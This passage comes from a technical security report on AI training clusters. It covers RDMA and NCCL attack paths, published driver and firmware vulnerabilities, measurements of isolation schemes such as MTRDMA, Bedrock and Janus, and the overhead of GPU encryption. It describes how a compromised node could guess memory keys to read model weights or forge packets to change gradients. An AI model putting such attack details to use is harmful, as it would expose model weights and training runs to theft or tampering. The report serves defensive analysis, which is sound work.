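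Forging a write into an NCCL connection is probably harder than forging one into a storage connection, although nobody seems to have tested this. On a 400 Gb/s link with 4,096-byte packets, a single busy connection goes through all 16.8 million sequence numbers in about 1.4 seconds, so an attacker who can't see the traffic has to guess a number that keeps changing. NCCL's large writes also span many packets, and a forged packet in the middle of one would more likely break the transfer than replace data unnoticed. But the sequence number stops changing whenever the GPUs are computing without communicating, and an attacker who can see the traffic doesn't have to guess it. A clumsy attack would most likely crash the run, while a careful one could change gradients without leaving anything in the host's logs.

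A compromised machine inside the job is the most serious case, because it doesn't have to forge anything. Its neighbours have connected to it and sent it remote keys for their intermediate buffers. If the keys are predictable, the attacker can use them to work out the keys for other memory that the same process has registered, such as the symmetric windows in newer NCCL versions. Reading that memory also requires its address, permission for remote reads, and a shared protection domain.

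If the compromised machine holds only part of the model, an attacker could remotely read the parts held by the machines it exchanges data with, but would still have to find the weights among everything else in GPU memory. *CloakLM* (2026) aims to make the weights harder to find by obfuscating the memory layout on GPUs that serve models to users.

Only one of the published attacks seems to have used NCCL, and it affects only speed. *LoRDMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker controls a few machines in a RoCE cluster and sends short, well-timed bursts of traffic. The switches respond by pausing their neighbours, the pauses spread, and congestion control then slows connections that share no link with the bursts. In simulations, compromising about 2% of the machines was enough to slow nearly every connection.

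On a real cloud cluster, the performance of NVIDIA's NCCL Tests fell by 18% to 56%. If these figures refer to bandwidth, communication would take up to 2.3 times as long, and a training step that spends 20% of its time on exposed communication would take up to about a quarter longer. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) reports that a malicious container can slow down others on the same machine by exhausting the NIC they share.

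### Newer cards and firmware

The newest card tested in *NeVerMore* was the ConnectX-6 Dx, and the newest in *Pythia* was the ConnectX-5. Training clusters now use ConnectX-7 and later cards, so the results don't necessarily apply to them. Whether an attack still works may depend on whether it exploits a flaw that the vendor can fix in firmware or behavior that the standard requires.

A firmware update can change the key generator, the starting values, and the rule that allows two queue pairs with the same destination. Current firmware may or may not still have these flaws. An operator can quickly check for the first two by registering a few memory regions, opening a few queue pairs, and restarting the machine to see whether the numbers repeat. The sample output in NVIDIA's GPUDirect documentation shows neighbouring keys three apart, which suggests that keys may still be predictable.

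The protocol itself uses a 24-bit sequence number, omits the sender number and lacks authentication. In 2025, *RoCE BALBOA* still described RoCE as lacking direct support for encryption, and its keys and sequence checks as insufficient.

Faster cards may make some attacks easier. An attacker who can send more packets per second needs less time to try every sequence number. Tsai and colleagues found that the delay their attack relied on was clearer on the ConnectX-4 and ConnectX-5 than on the ConnectX-3. They expected the gap to keep growing, because the cards' on-board memory was speeding up much faster than the PCIe bus and main memory.

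## Published vulnerabilities in the drivers, libraries and firmware

Vulnerability records differ from laboratory attacks as evidence because they document mistakes found in particular versions of software and firmware. A flaw enters the public catalogue when an authorised organisation gives it a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Most entries also get a severity score from 0 to 10, and analysts at the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) often add their own. The records contain only flaws that somebody found and published, so a component without entries may be sound, or few people may have examined it.

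### Flaws in the kernel's RDMA drivers

CVE-2016-4565 is the security hole that Mellanox described to Linux developers. Programs passed RDMA commands to the kernel through write(), the system call that sends data to a file or device. The kernel carried out each command and wrote its reply into the program's memory. The developers' note on the fix, in Android KVM's *IB/security*, explains that a user could trigger the call in ways that made the kernel write the reply to a kernel memory address the user had chosen. A program that can overwrite kernel memory can often take over the machine. NVD's *CVE-2016-4565 Detail* scores the flaw 7.8 for an attacker with only an ordinary local account.

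The immediate fix made the kernel refuse suspicious calls, and the developers planned to replace the interface later. They noted that the interface generally exists only on machines with RDMA hardware. Most Linux users were therefore unaffected, but every machine in an RDMA training cluster has that hardware.

Drivers can also misconfigure the NIC's own checks. In *RDMA/nes*, Latif fixed an older flaw of this kind in another vendor's driver, which let unprivileged programs use a reserved key with the value zero. With this key, a program could access any address the card could reach, without first registering the memory. Latif noted that this usually meant all the memory in the system, and that administrators normally give cluster software the card access that the attack required.

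CVE-2023-25775 affects Intel's RDMA driver. Intel (2023) reported that an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network without logging in, and credited its own employees with finding it. Bednarz (2023) explains in *RDMA/irdma* that the flaw arose because kernel code could register a memory region with a length of zero, which switched off the card's length checks. The driver now refuses such registrations unless the calling code explicitly asks for an unsafe global key. NCCL registers its memory from user space, so the flaw was more relevant to kernel modules such as storage clients.

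A cluster with only NVIDIA cards would load neither of these drivers, but it would load mlx5, the subject of CVE-2024-26907. Levin (2024) posted the patch in *RDMA/mlx5*. It was prompted by a warning from a kernel feature that compares each memory copy with the declared size of its destination, because the driver was copying 56 bytes into a field declared as two bytes long. But this field marks the start of a longer area, and the driver already limits the copy to the room left there. The patch gives the same location a second name with no fixed length and uses that name in the copy, without changing which bytes the driver copies or where it puts them.

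The CVE entry therefore describes a false alarm. The most likely harm is a crash on machines whose administrators have set the kernel to halt at any warning. The logged case came from an ssh session over IP over InfiniBand, which a fixed training cluster may not use. Yet Red Hat's *CVE-2024-26907* (2024) describes a possible use-after-free that could let an attacker gain privileges, and nothing in the patch matches that description. Red Hat rated the impact low but shipped the fix in updates from July 2024 to May 2025.

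### Bulletins on NIC firmware and the GPU driver

NVIDIA's entries for its network cards describe more serious flaws. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) reproduces NVIDIA's entry of 1 July 2026 for one of them. The flaw lets a local user with access to a virtual function send crafted input to the card's command interface, write outside the intended memory and possibly run code on the card. A virtual function is a virtual NIC that the host can assign to one virtual machine or container. *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a second flaw in the same words. Both score 9.0.

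These two flaws weaken the case for using virtual functions to isolate a monitoring agent or storage client from the training job. The packet injection in *NeVerMore* fails if each user has a separate virtual function, but a process with its own virtual function can also reach the firmware's command interface. An operator can still use virtual functions, but has to trust the firmware to keep them apart.

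The firmware fix probably came out well before the public record. Lutra Security's copy of the record lists ConnectX firmware on the main branch as vulnerable before version 46.3008. In March 2026, Dell asked customers with ConnectX-7 cards to install version 28.46.30.48 (*DSA-2026-121*, 2026), which appears from its numbering to be later than 46.3008. Customers who updated then would have had the fix about four months before NVIDIA published the flaw. During those months, an attacker able to compare firmware releases could have found the flaw and exploited it on cards that had not been updated.

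Dell issued that advisory for a different flaw, CVE-2025-23299, in the management interface of the same cards. INCIBE's entry, *CVE-2025-23299* (2025), is dated 22 October 2025 and gives the flaw a score of 6.7 because the attacker needs high privileges. Dell's advisory followed more than four months later, so an operator who gets firmware only through a server maker may run vulnerable code long after NVIDIA has published a fix. The advisory also covers ConnectX-8, so flaws of this kind affect the current generation of cards, not only the older ones in the laboratory studies.

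Other recent entries cover neighbouring parts of the network stack:

- In October 2024, NVIDIA fixed a ConnectX firmware flaw, CVE-2024-0105, which the UAE Cyber Security Council lists at 8.9. An attacker could tamper with data or interrupt service.
- In July 2025, NVIDIA fixed CVE-2025-23263 in its network driver package, according to AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory*. Machines that use the older nvidia-peermem route to GPU memory often have this package.
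- In July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-65094 in BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* gives a score of 9.0 and reports that an attacker could write chosen data to unintended memory locations. The flaw is in virtio-net, which presents virtual network cards, so a cluster that doesn't use this feature may avoid it.

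From January 2018 to March 2025, NVIDIA published 24 security bulletins about its GPU display driver and two about ConnectX network cards, although it acquired the ConnectX line only in 2020. Many of the driver bulletins cover Windows as well as Linux, so fewer than 24 matter to a training cluster.

In May 2026, NVIDIA fixed 14 more flaws in its GPU drivers and related software, as TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports. An alert from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, describes the most severe, CVE-2026-24187 (score 8.8), as a use-after-free in the Linux driver that could let an attacker run code and gain privileges. Another flaw in the same alert gives a user improper access to GPU resources through the driver's kernel layer. A flaw of this kind can expose the model's weights even if NCCL, the NIC and the network have no flaws.

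### The missing record for NCCL and RCCL

None of the bulletins on NVIDIA's list from January 2018 to March 2025 is about NCCL, and no CVE for NCCL seems to have appeared since. RCCL doesn't seem to have one either. CVELogic's *amd rocm CVE Vulnerabilities* lists two entries for ROCm, the AMD software platform that includes RCCL, and both concern the security processor built into AMD's chips. AMD has also disclosed a flaw, scored 9.2 on a newer version of the scale, in a ROCm monitoring tool that accepted connections on any network address. The tool is a separate program that operators can remove without affecting RCCL.

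NVIDIA publishes bulletins about software of this type. Its list has 11 for the CUDA toolkit, the package for building GPU programs. In August 2025 it issued others for Megatron-LM, the NeMo training framework and the optimisation library Apex, according to heise's *Nvidia plugs security holes in AI software*. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA patches multiple flaws including critical RCE vulnerability in Apex* reports that more followed on 24 March 2026, with five CVE numbers for Megatron-LM alone. The gap in the record therefore isn't due to a rule that excludes open-source training software.

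One possible explanation is that NCCL is unusually sound. It mainly receives data from other processes in the same job, so it has few sources of hostile input, which may well reduce the number of exploitable flaws. But its code changes with every release, and its inspector plugin has had use-after-free bugs, so it would be surprising if the main library had never contained a similar mistake.

A lack of scrutiny is at least as plausible an explanation for NCCL's empty record. NVIDIA credits one researcher, Kai Lu of Palo Alto Networks, with nine of the ten CUDA toolkit flaws it published in February 2025. One group of nine researchers found all three ConnectX flaws of April 2023. A component's record can therefore depend largely on which targets a few people choose, and NCCL's may be empty because nobody was interested in it. NCCL is also an unattractive target for outside researchers because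 it normally runs inside closed clusters that they can't reach.

NVIDIA may also fix security flaws in NCCL as ordinary bugs. It assigns the CVE numbers for its own products, so it decides which fixes get one. It also asks researchers to report flaws privately rather than through GitHub, so NCCL's public issue tracker wouldn't show how many it has received. The release notes give some support to this explanation. The data-corruption bug fixed in version 2.31.2 does not seem to have a CVE number, although the kernel team gave one to the mlx5 change, which altered no data.

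An operator who relied on a feed of CVE entries wouldn't have heard about this corruption bug. The release notes don't prove that NVIDIA is hiding vulnerabilities, though. Nobody has shown that an attacker could trigger the corruption on purpose, and a vendor can reasonably treat a bug that only a trusted job can cause as a reliability problem.

Some weaknesses also fall outside what the developers count as a vulnerability. PyTorch's developers, like NVIDIA with NCCL, leave network security to the user. Their security policy reserves PyTorch's distributed features for internal communication, because these features have no authorisation and send messages unencrypted. The developers also warn that anyone with access to the network may be able to run code with the privileges of the user running PyTorch. Under such policies, a training job that accepts connections from strangers is behaving as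 documented, so a report of this would probably not get a CVE number.

NCCL's empty vulnerability record is most likely due to both little scrutiny and unlabelled fixes, so it is weak evidence that NCCL is safe. This matters most to an operator who maintains a trimmed version of NCCL and has to port security fixes to it, because NVIDIA doesn't mark which fixes are security fixes. The safe course is to review every bug fix in every release, which adds recurring work to the one-off job of deleting code.

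### Why the counts are hard to compare

Practices for assigning CVE numbers differ too much to rank the layers of the stack by CVE count. In 2016, the write() flaw got its number after Salvatore Bonaccorso reported it on a public mailing list, when the fix was already in a test release of Linux. *CVE Request* (Droneaud, 2016) quotes the message. At the time, a fix usually had no CVE number unless someone asked for one.

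The Linux kernel project began assigning its own CVE numbers in February 2024. Its CVE team assigns one to almost any fix that might affect security, reasoning that nearly any kernel bug could turn out to be exploitable. The number of kernel CVEs rose sharply as a result, so the increase is little evidence that the code got worse. The difference between mlx5's entries since 2024 and NCCL's empty record mostly reflects different policies for assigning CVEs. The firmware's short list of serious flaws likewise reflects what NVIDIA chose to announce about code that outsiders can't read.

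The kernel's policy also affects operators who want a small, stable code base. *CVE-2024-26907* (Kroah-Hartman, 2024), the announcement of the mlx5 entry, recommends moving to the latest stable kernel and advises against picking out individual fixes, because the developers never test them alone. Operators who follow this advice have to accept new code with every fix, while those who freeze a reviewed kernel have to sort through a long list of entries, many of them probably as harmless as the mlx5 entry.

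Different organisations can give the same flaw very different severity scores, so the scores aren't a reliable way to sort the flaws. Wiz's *CVE-2023-25775* lists NVD's score for the Intel flaw alongside Intel's own, and OSV's *CVE-2024-26907* (2024), from a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the mlx5 flaw a different score from Red Hat's.

| Flaw | Source of the score | Score | Main assumption |
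|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-25775, Intel driver | Intel | 5.6 | Hard to exploit, with limited effects |
| CVE-2023-25775, Intel driver | NVD | 9.8 | Easy to exploit, with severe effects |
| CVE-2024-26907, mlx5 driver | Red Hat | 6.7 | The attacker already has high privileges |
| CVE-2024-26907, mlx5 driver | OSV | 7.8 | The attacker has an ordinary account |

A score also doesn't show whether a given machine is exposed. Amazon Linux's *CVE-2023-25775* (2023) lists all of Amazon's kernels as unaffected by the flaw that NVD scored at 9.8. For the mlx5 entry, NVD's *CVE-2024-26907 Detail* notes that the kernel team supplied no score and that NVD's analysts worked from publicly available information. Sorting fixes by score would put the mlx5 fix, which copies the same bytes to the same place as the code it replaced, ahead of the fix for the management-interface flaw in NVIDIA's firmware.

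### AI-assisted bug hunting

AI tools have started to change how much scrutiny code gets. NVIDIA credits CVE-2025-33250 jointly to a team at Tencent and to Atuin, an automated vulnerability discovery engine, and thanks an AI agent from the security company Wiz for another contribution. Neither seems to involve NCCL or the RDMA drivers.

It is harder to tell whether AI helped find bugs in the kernel's RDMA code, because fixes often don't record how the bug was found. In July 2026, Brown (2026), in *linux-next*, merged a fix to the Intel RDMA driver for a crash that a user could trigger while creating a queue pair. Two kernel source trees had received the fix separately. Brown doesn't say how the bug was found, so we can't tell from the message whether AI was involved.

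NCCL's source code is public, and AI models can now read a library of its size at low cost, so it may get more scrutiny. If researchers search it thoroughly and still find little, the lack of published vulnerabilities will become good evidence of its quality. Until then, the attacker that SL5 assumes can run the same search and keep the results secret, so any flaws it finds would not appear as CVEs.

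## Measurements of access control and isolation on RDMA networks

Patches don't protect against unpublished flaws, so an operator may want extra checks between the processes and machines that share an RDMA network. RDMA transfers bypass the kernel for speed, and the overhead of adding a check depends mostly on how often it runs. A check at set-up runs once for each queue pair or memory region. On a 400 Gb/s link carrying NCCL's 512 KiB chunks, a check on every transfer would run about 95,000 times a second, and a check on every 4,096-byte packet about 12 million times a second.

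### How one container starves its neighbours

*Noisy Neighbor* measured how badly one container (a group of processes that the kernel separates from the rest of the machine) can hurt others by filling the on-board NIC memory they share. The test used two servers with BlueField-3 cards and gave each container its own virtual function. The attacker had a container on each server and followed the RDMA rules.

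When the attacker flooded the card with queue pairs and small requests, a victim's bandwidth fell 93.9%, from 26.61 Gb/s to 1.64 Gb/s, while the attacker stayed below 5 Gb/s. In a run with three victims, each lost more than 90% of its bandwidth within 40 seconds. In another attack, the attacker kept accessing new memory addresses, which raised a victim's latency from 1.56 µs to 1,746 µs. Floods of write requests also made the card send more than 42,000 PAUSE frames, which tell the device at the other end of the link to stop sending.

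Throttling helped only a little. An attacker capped at 4 Gb/s and given a 10% share of the link still cut its neighbours' bandwidth by 73.4%. The cap hardly restricts an attacker that needs less than 5 Gb/s, and it doesn't limit how much of the card's memory the attacker fills. *Noisy Neighbor* proposes a remedy, HT-Verbs, which is only a design so far. It would monitor each container's use of the card and slow down the abusive ones.

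These attacks can't reveal weights, but they could badly delay a training run. If a job lost the same share of its bandwidth, its communication would take 16 times as long, and a step that spends 20% of its time on exposed communication would take about four times as long. But the victims started at only 27 Gb/s, so the percentages may not apply to a card running at full speed.

### Checks in the library and the kernel

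A limit on queue pairs addresses the cause more directly than a limit on bandwidth. *MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts one in a software layer in front of the verbs library. When a program asks to create a queue pair or register memory, the layer refuses the request if the program has used up its quota. Transfers still go straight to the NIC.

On a 100 Gb/s link between two servers with ConnectX-6 cards, an attacker with 100 queue pairs cut a victim's bandwidth from 91.5 to 5.0 Gb/s. With the quota on, the victim kept 91.45 Gb/s. With PeRF and Justitia, two earlier systems that schedule the traffic of existing queue pairs, the victim still lost 88% and 87% of its bandwidth, respectively.

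Creating a queue pair took 276 µs on average with the quota and 240 µs without it. A training process with two queue pairs to each of 1,023 others would therefore take about 75 ms longer to start. With 256 processes creating queue pairs at once, the typical delay reached 25 ms, but it grew just as much without MTRDMA because the kernel handles these requests one after another. Bandwidth stayed within 1% of the baseline for messages from 512 bytes to 8 MiB.

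The quota on queue pairs has to be low. On a BlueField-3 card, the victim lost 13.8% when the attacker could open eight queue pairs but lost nothing when it could open four. In *Noisy Neighbor*, an attacker with at most eight queue pairs on the same model of card took 93.9%. The set-ups differ too much for a close comparison, but a quota that works on one machine may fail on another.

MTRDMA's layer runs inside the process that it restricts, so a hostile program can skip it. Wang and colleagues call it resource containment, not a security boundary. They add a guard that decides which processes may open the RDMA device, and they use Linux's existing cap on RDMA objects. A program that skipped the layer and called the original verbs functions created all 100 of the queue pairs it requested without these defences, and nine with a cap of 20 objects. The cap was less effective against a program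 that used the card's own driver library, which created 19 of the 20 queue pairs it requested, and one that sent raw commands to the kernel, which created all 20. In a longer run of raw commands, the cap stopped the program after it had created 25 of 30 queue pairs.

Linux's cap may be enough for a training cluster. With a limit of 20 objects and no MTRDMA, the victim lost about 30%, all from ordinary competition for the link. Wang and colleagues reject the cap for clouds because it counts queue pairs and memory regions together. Under a limit of 20, a key-value store that needed two queue pairs and 1,000 regions could register only 13 regions. But the operator of a fixed cluster knows which services run on each machine and can set a separate limit for each service. A monitoring agent that never uses RDMA can have a limit of zero.

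The kernel could also check every transfer. In designs such as *CoRD* (2023), a program makes a system call to post each request, and the NIC still moves the data. If each call took, for illustration, 1 µs, the 95,000 calls a second on a 400 Gb/s link would occupy about a tenth of one processor core. At a Rubin GPU's 0.45 TB/s, the calls would occupy most of a core per GPU. For large transfers, the calls would mainly use processor time, because NCCL can queue the next chunk while the NIC sends the current one. Small messages would be slowed more, since an extra microsecond is a large part of their latency.

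This arrangement restores only part of the kernel's control. The kernel could check the requests that its own machine sends but not the reads and writes that arrive from other machines, because the receiving machine's CPU takes no part in them. An attacker with administrator rights on another machine could switch off the check there. The kernel also couldn't check requests that GPU code gives directly to the NIC, as newer versions of NCCL allow.

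Linux's device-memory TCP doesn't use RDMA. The NIC splits each incoming packet, writes the payload straight into GPU memory and passes the headers to the kernel, which runs ordinary TCP on them. The kernel can again apply its firewall rules and count traffic in both directions, although it can't read the payload. No other machine holds a key to GPU memory, so attacks that guess or steal remote keys don't work.

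Device-memory TCP could also shrink the stack. If nothing else on the machine needs RDMA, the operator can leave out rdma-core and drivers/infiniband, about 495,000 lines by the published counts. But the kernel would have to process headers for up to 12 million packets a second on each 400 Gb/s link, unless the NIC or the driver merges packets first. NCCL would also need a network plugin to use device-memory TCP, because its built-in socket code copies data through main memory.

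### Checks in the cluster manager

HPE's Slingshot, a supercomputer network with up to 200 Gb/s per port, already checks access at set-up. Its driver admits a process to a virtual network only if the process's user or group is on a list. The switches can then restrict packets to cards in the same virtual network. A program inside a container may be able to bypass the driver's check by changing its own user ID.

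Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap*, made the driver check the container's network namespace instead. The kernel assigns this identifier, and a program in the container can't change it. A new service in Kubernetes, a system for running containers on clusters, gives each job its own virtual network.

In tests between two machines, throughput and latency stayed within 1% of the unmodified network's. The median job took 3.5% longer to start when jobs arrived in a gradual ramp, and 1.6% longer when 500 arrived at once. The driver never rechecks a connection, so the service waits 30 seconds before giving a finished job's network number to another job, and forces the old job's containers to stop within that time. The scheme depends on Kubernetes being secure, because anyone who controls its management layer can put an intruder's container on the training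 job's network.

Oracle describes a similar arrangement in its commercial cloud, where customers rent whole machines and have administrator rights on them. On its RoCE clusters, a machine can't reach the training network until it has authenticated. Oracle's control system then configures the switch port for the customer's cluster, so the isolation doesn't depend on software that the customer could alter.

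Oracle's InfiniBand clusters, which it introduced with NVIDIA's GB200 machines, required more work:

- Every customer cluster has its own partition. Machines are also limited members of a default partition, which they need to reach the subnet manager.
- The neighbouring switch checks the partition key as well as the card, and the card accepts only signed firmware.
- The subnet manager gives every device its own management key and changes the keys daily. Many operators use one key for the whole network.
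- A firewall in the card's firmware blocks subnet management packets from the customer's machine. Oracle locks this setting before handing the machine over.

Oracle's engineers also found that an administrator can change a card's 64-bit identity, which contradicts NVIDIA's description of forged identities as nearly impossible. Oracle therefore records every identity in the factory and gives the subnet manager a complete map of the network. If a card's identity is wrong for its position, the subnet manager disables that card's port but not the port of the card with the genuine identity.

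Oracle publishes no measurements of how much this isolation slows the network and no results from outside testers. But it sells these clusters for AI training, where customers would notice a large slowdown, and InfiniBand packets carry a partition key whether or not an operator uses partitions for isolation. Oracle's account is therefore fair evidence that groups of machines can be isolated from each other without slowing training much. The isolation doesn't protect against an attacker inside the training job's own partition, and it adds the subnet manager and Oracle's control system to the code that customers have to trust.

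### Checks in the switch

A switch can also check each packet. Xing and colleagues built Bedrock on a programmable Tofino switch and tested it with 25 Gb/s ConnectX-4 cards. The switch stores the port that each machine's address belongs to and drops any packet whose source address doesn't match the port it arrived through, so an administrator on one machine can't pose as another machine.

An attacker on the victim's own machine sends from the right port, so Bedrock also runs a small program in the kernel that records which process created each queue pair. When a process connects a queue pair, the program replaces the destination number with the sender's own queue pair number. The switch translates that number back to the real destination, using a table of connections that both ends have set up. An ordinary process can no longer reach someone else's connection by pointing a new queue pair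 at it, as in *NeVerMore*.

This translation has a drawback that Bedrock's timing figures don't measure. The switch can't recompute RDMA's end-to-end checksum after changing a packet, so Xing and colleagues turned the checksum off and relied on Ethernet's. But switches compute a new Ethernet checksum before sending a packet on, so data corrupted inside a switch could arrive with a valid checksum. Training would gain protection against forged packets but lose a safeguard against accidental corruption.

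For requests of 16 to 4,096 bytes, Bedrock increased average request latency by 3.2% and lowered throughput by 1.0%. Setting up a queue pair took 7.11 ms, up from 7.04 ms. The same defences on a programmable network card cut throughput by up to 53%. The switch also logs RDMA request metadata and sends it to a separate server, which restores the audit trail that kernel bypass removes.

Bedrock's rules can refuse particular operations, which suggests a low-overhead defence for training clusters. NCCL 2.19.1 uses only RDMA writes to move gradients between machines. A switch that dropped every read request between training machines would let the job continue but prevent a compromised machine from using a guessed key to read weights from other machines' memory. The compromised machine could still write to that memory. The rule would not block NCCL's loop-back read, as a kernel ban on remote reads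 would. Storage traffic and any newer NCCL features that use reads would need exceptions, and nobody seems to have tested the idea.

Bedrock treats the network as trusted, so it does not protect against an attacker in the switch. It also reads the RDMA headers, which encryption below the RDMA layer would hide from it.

### Checks on the network card

*JANUS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moved the per-packet check onto the processors of a BlueField-3 card. Traffic between two containers on one machine passes through the card but normally not through the switch, so a check on the card covers both this traffic and traffic between machines. An operator's rules can match the sender, receiver, queue pair, operation and memory address. For example, a rule can let one machine read a certain range of addresses and refuse it all other access.

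Chen and colleagues connected two servers by a 200 Gb/s link and loaded 300,000 rules. They generated two kinds of traffic, one that imitated the large packets of language model training and one with the small requests of a key-value store. They also ran Bedrock and FreeFlow. In FreeFlow, software on the host handles the containers' RDMA traffic.

| | Large packets, throughput | Large packets, 99th-percentile latency | Small requests, throughput |
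|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 197 Gb/s | 3.64 µs | 121 Gb/s |
| Janus, on the card | 195 Gb/s | 4.33 µs | 102 Gb/s |
| Bedrock, in the switch | 198 Gb/s | 7.06 µs | 19.2 Gb/s |
| FreeFlow, in host software | 24.6 Gb/s | 64.93 µs | 11.81 Gb/s |

The card's memory is slow compared with the packet rate, so Janus gives each thread its own small table of recently used rules. Without such optimisations, throughput was several times lower in some tests. Bedrock did much worse on small requests in these tests than in its designers' own tests, which used a much slower network.

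RDMA packets don't carry the sender's queue pair number, so Janus's rules for data traffic can't include it. If the sender's machine is shared, another process on it that targets the same remote queue pair could probably produce packets that satisfy the rule. Bedrock's kernel program addresses this case.

NVIDIA's newer hardware takes a similar approach. According to NVIDIA, a BlueField-4 card can program and monitor the ConnectX-9 cards that carry training traffic without using the host's processor. Customers can send data through the ConnectX-9 cards but can't access their management functions. This would prevent an attacker who has taken over the host's operating system from changing the network's rules. NVIDIA gives no measurements of the overhead.

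Storage clients may also need RDMA, and they too could run on the card. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* moved one onto BlueField-3 and found that, over RDMA, it ran about as fast there as on the host. With the client on the card, the operator could reserve the host's RDMA device for the training job. The prototype delivers data to the card's own memory, though, and the paper leaves direct delivery to GPUs for future work.

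### What the tests imply for training

Performance doesn't rule out isolation in these measurements, except where host software has to handle the traffic itself. Janus made communication about 1% slower for large packets, so even a training step that spends 55% of its time on exposed communication would take only 0.6% longer. FreeFlow made communication eight times slower, so a step that spends just 20% of its time on exposed communication would take 2.4 times as long. Set-up checks add milliseconds at the start of a job that may run for weeks, but they can't stop a packet forged after set-up.

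Added latency also accumulates over the steps of a large ring. Janus added 0.69 µs of latency at the 99th percentile. If every one of the 2,046 steps in an all-reduce across 1,024 GPUs were delayed by that much, the all-reduce would take 1.4 ms longer, nearly 3% of the roughly 52 ms that a 1 GB vector needs on 400 Gb/s links.

None of these experiments seems to have run a GPU collective, let alone a full training job:

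| Design | When it checks | What the test ran | Scale of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTRDMA | Set-up | RDMA benchmarks and a key-value store | Two servers, 100 Gb/s, up to 256 processes |
| Slingshot extension | Set-up | Messages between two processes | Two machines, up to 500 jobs for start-up times |
| Bedrock | Every packet | Key-value requests | One client and one server, 25 Gb/s |
| Janus | Every packet | Imitated training and key-value traffic | Two servers, 200 Gb/s |

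Janus comes closest, but its 200 Gb/s is one eighteenth of the network bandwidth NVIDIA lists for a single Rubin GPU. An operator would spread that traffic over several cards, each of which would still have to check more than 200 Gb/s. BlueField-3's packet processors were 94% busy without Janus's rules and 98% busy with them. If those figures reflect real work and not waiting threads, the card has little spare capacity to check faster links. Training traffic is easier to check in one respect, because a job reuses the same connections for a long time, so the card would find most rules in its fast memory.

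The checks also add code. MTRDMA has about 6,400 lines and Bedrock about 6,700, each more than a sixth the size of NCCL 2.22.3. The Slingshot scheme needs a modified driver, a plugin, a service and a database. How much this matters depends on where the code runs. MTRDMA's layer would have access to the weights if the operator loaded it into the training process, but not if only the other services on the machine used it. A flaw in the Slingshot service could let an intruder's container onto the job's network, but the service itself handles no model data. Janus runs on a card that already handles the gradients, so it adds code to a device that an operator who doesn't encrypt them has to trust anyway. The Linux kernel's limit on RDMA objects requires only a setting.

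## Measurements of encrypted communication between GPUs

Access checks control which processes and machines may exchange data, but the NICs and switches that carry the data can still read it. Encryption inside the GPU would prevent this. Each GPU would encrypt its data and attach an authentication tag before the data left the chip, and the receiving GPU would check the tag and decrypt the data. The proxy thread, network plugin, verbs library, kernel drivers and NIC would still be needed to move the data, but they would handle only ciphertext.

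### What encryption removes from trust

NVIDIA protects traffic between its GPUs' trusted execution environments with AES-GCM, a standard cipher mode. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it encrypts and authenticates data. Encryption runs a counter through the AES cipher and combines the output with the data. It treats each 16-byte block separately, so a GPU can process many blocks at once. Authentication applies a chain of multiplications to the ciphertext, each of which needs the previous result, to produce a tag that depends on every byte and on the secret key.

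An attacker on the path can then neither read the data nor change it unnoticed, but can still stall the run and observe the sizes and timing of messages. Two other things still need trust:

- Key set-up. The GPUs have to agree on keys without the host learning them. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each Blackwell GPU has a private signing key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip at manufacture. The GPU signs a report on its state, and a verification service compares the report with known-good values before the operator releases any secrets. NVIDIA runs this service remotely, so an air-gapped cluster would need a verifier of its own.
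- GPU firmware. Data is in plaintext inside the GPU, where NVIDIA's firmware runs. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. A signature proves where the firmware came from, but the firmware may still have flaws.

Encrypting the traffic doesn't by itself remove NCCL from the trusted code base. NCCL runs inside the training process, which can make the GPU copy its memory to the host, and NCCL's GPU code works on plaintext because it adds the gradients.

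A system could exclude the NIC and its firmware from its trusted code base if the GPU exposed only ciphertext buffers to them. NCCL's older staged design suits this better than symmetric memory, because the GPU already copies each chunk through an intermediate buffer and could encrypt it during that copy.

### Software encryption on two to eight GPUs

Lee and colleagues measured how much encrypting traffic between GPUs slows data-parallel training inside one machine. They trained two ResNet image models, two BERT language models and two GPT-2 models with and without encryption. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for confidential training across several GPUs in one virtual machine, so the researchers wrote the encryption and authentication as ordinary GPU programs. Their results therefore apply to encryption in GPU software, not to encryption hardware in the links.

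The number of cryptographic operations follows from the ring all-reduce, which takes 2(n − 1) steps for n GPUs. In each step, a GPU encrypts one outgoing segment and decrypts one incoming segment, so each all-reduce requires 4(n − 1) operations per GPU. PyTorch splits the gradients into buckets and starts an all-reduce for each bucket as soon as it is full. With k buckets per training step, the total is

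4k(n − 1).

GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the study, has 142 buckets (k = 142), so on four GPUs each GPU performs 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations in every training step. With ResNet-50, which has five buckets, each GPU performs 60.

| GPUs | Operations per step for GPT-2 XL | Data each GPU encrypts and decrypts | Step time compared with no encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 568 | 2 times the gradients | 2.0 times (ResNet-50) to 16.8 times (GPT-2 Large) |
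| 4 | 1,704 | 3 times the gradients | 8.68 times on average, 41.6 times for GPT-2 XL |
| 8 | 3,976 | 3.5 times the gradients | 16 times on average, 81.8 times for GPT-2 XL |

The four-GPU average is probably a geometric mean, since an ordinary mean over the six models would be above 16. GPT-2 Large slowed down by a factor of 42.4, and every model slowed down by a factor of at least 3.3.

The operation count can mislead because each segment shrinks as the ring grows. As the third column shows, the data that a GPU encrypts and decrypts comes to 4(n − 1)/n times the size of the gradients, always less than four times their size. An encryption engine that processed a fixed number of bytes per second would need only a sixth more time on eight GPUs than on four. In the experiment, GPT-2 XL's slowdown roughly doubled, so most of the overhead came from starting each operation rather than from the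 amount of data.

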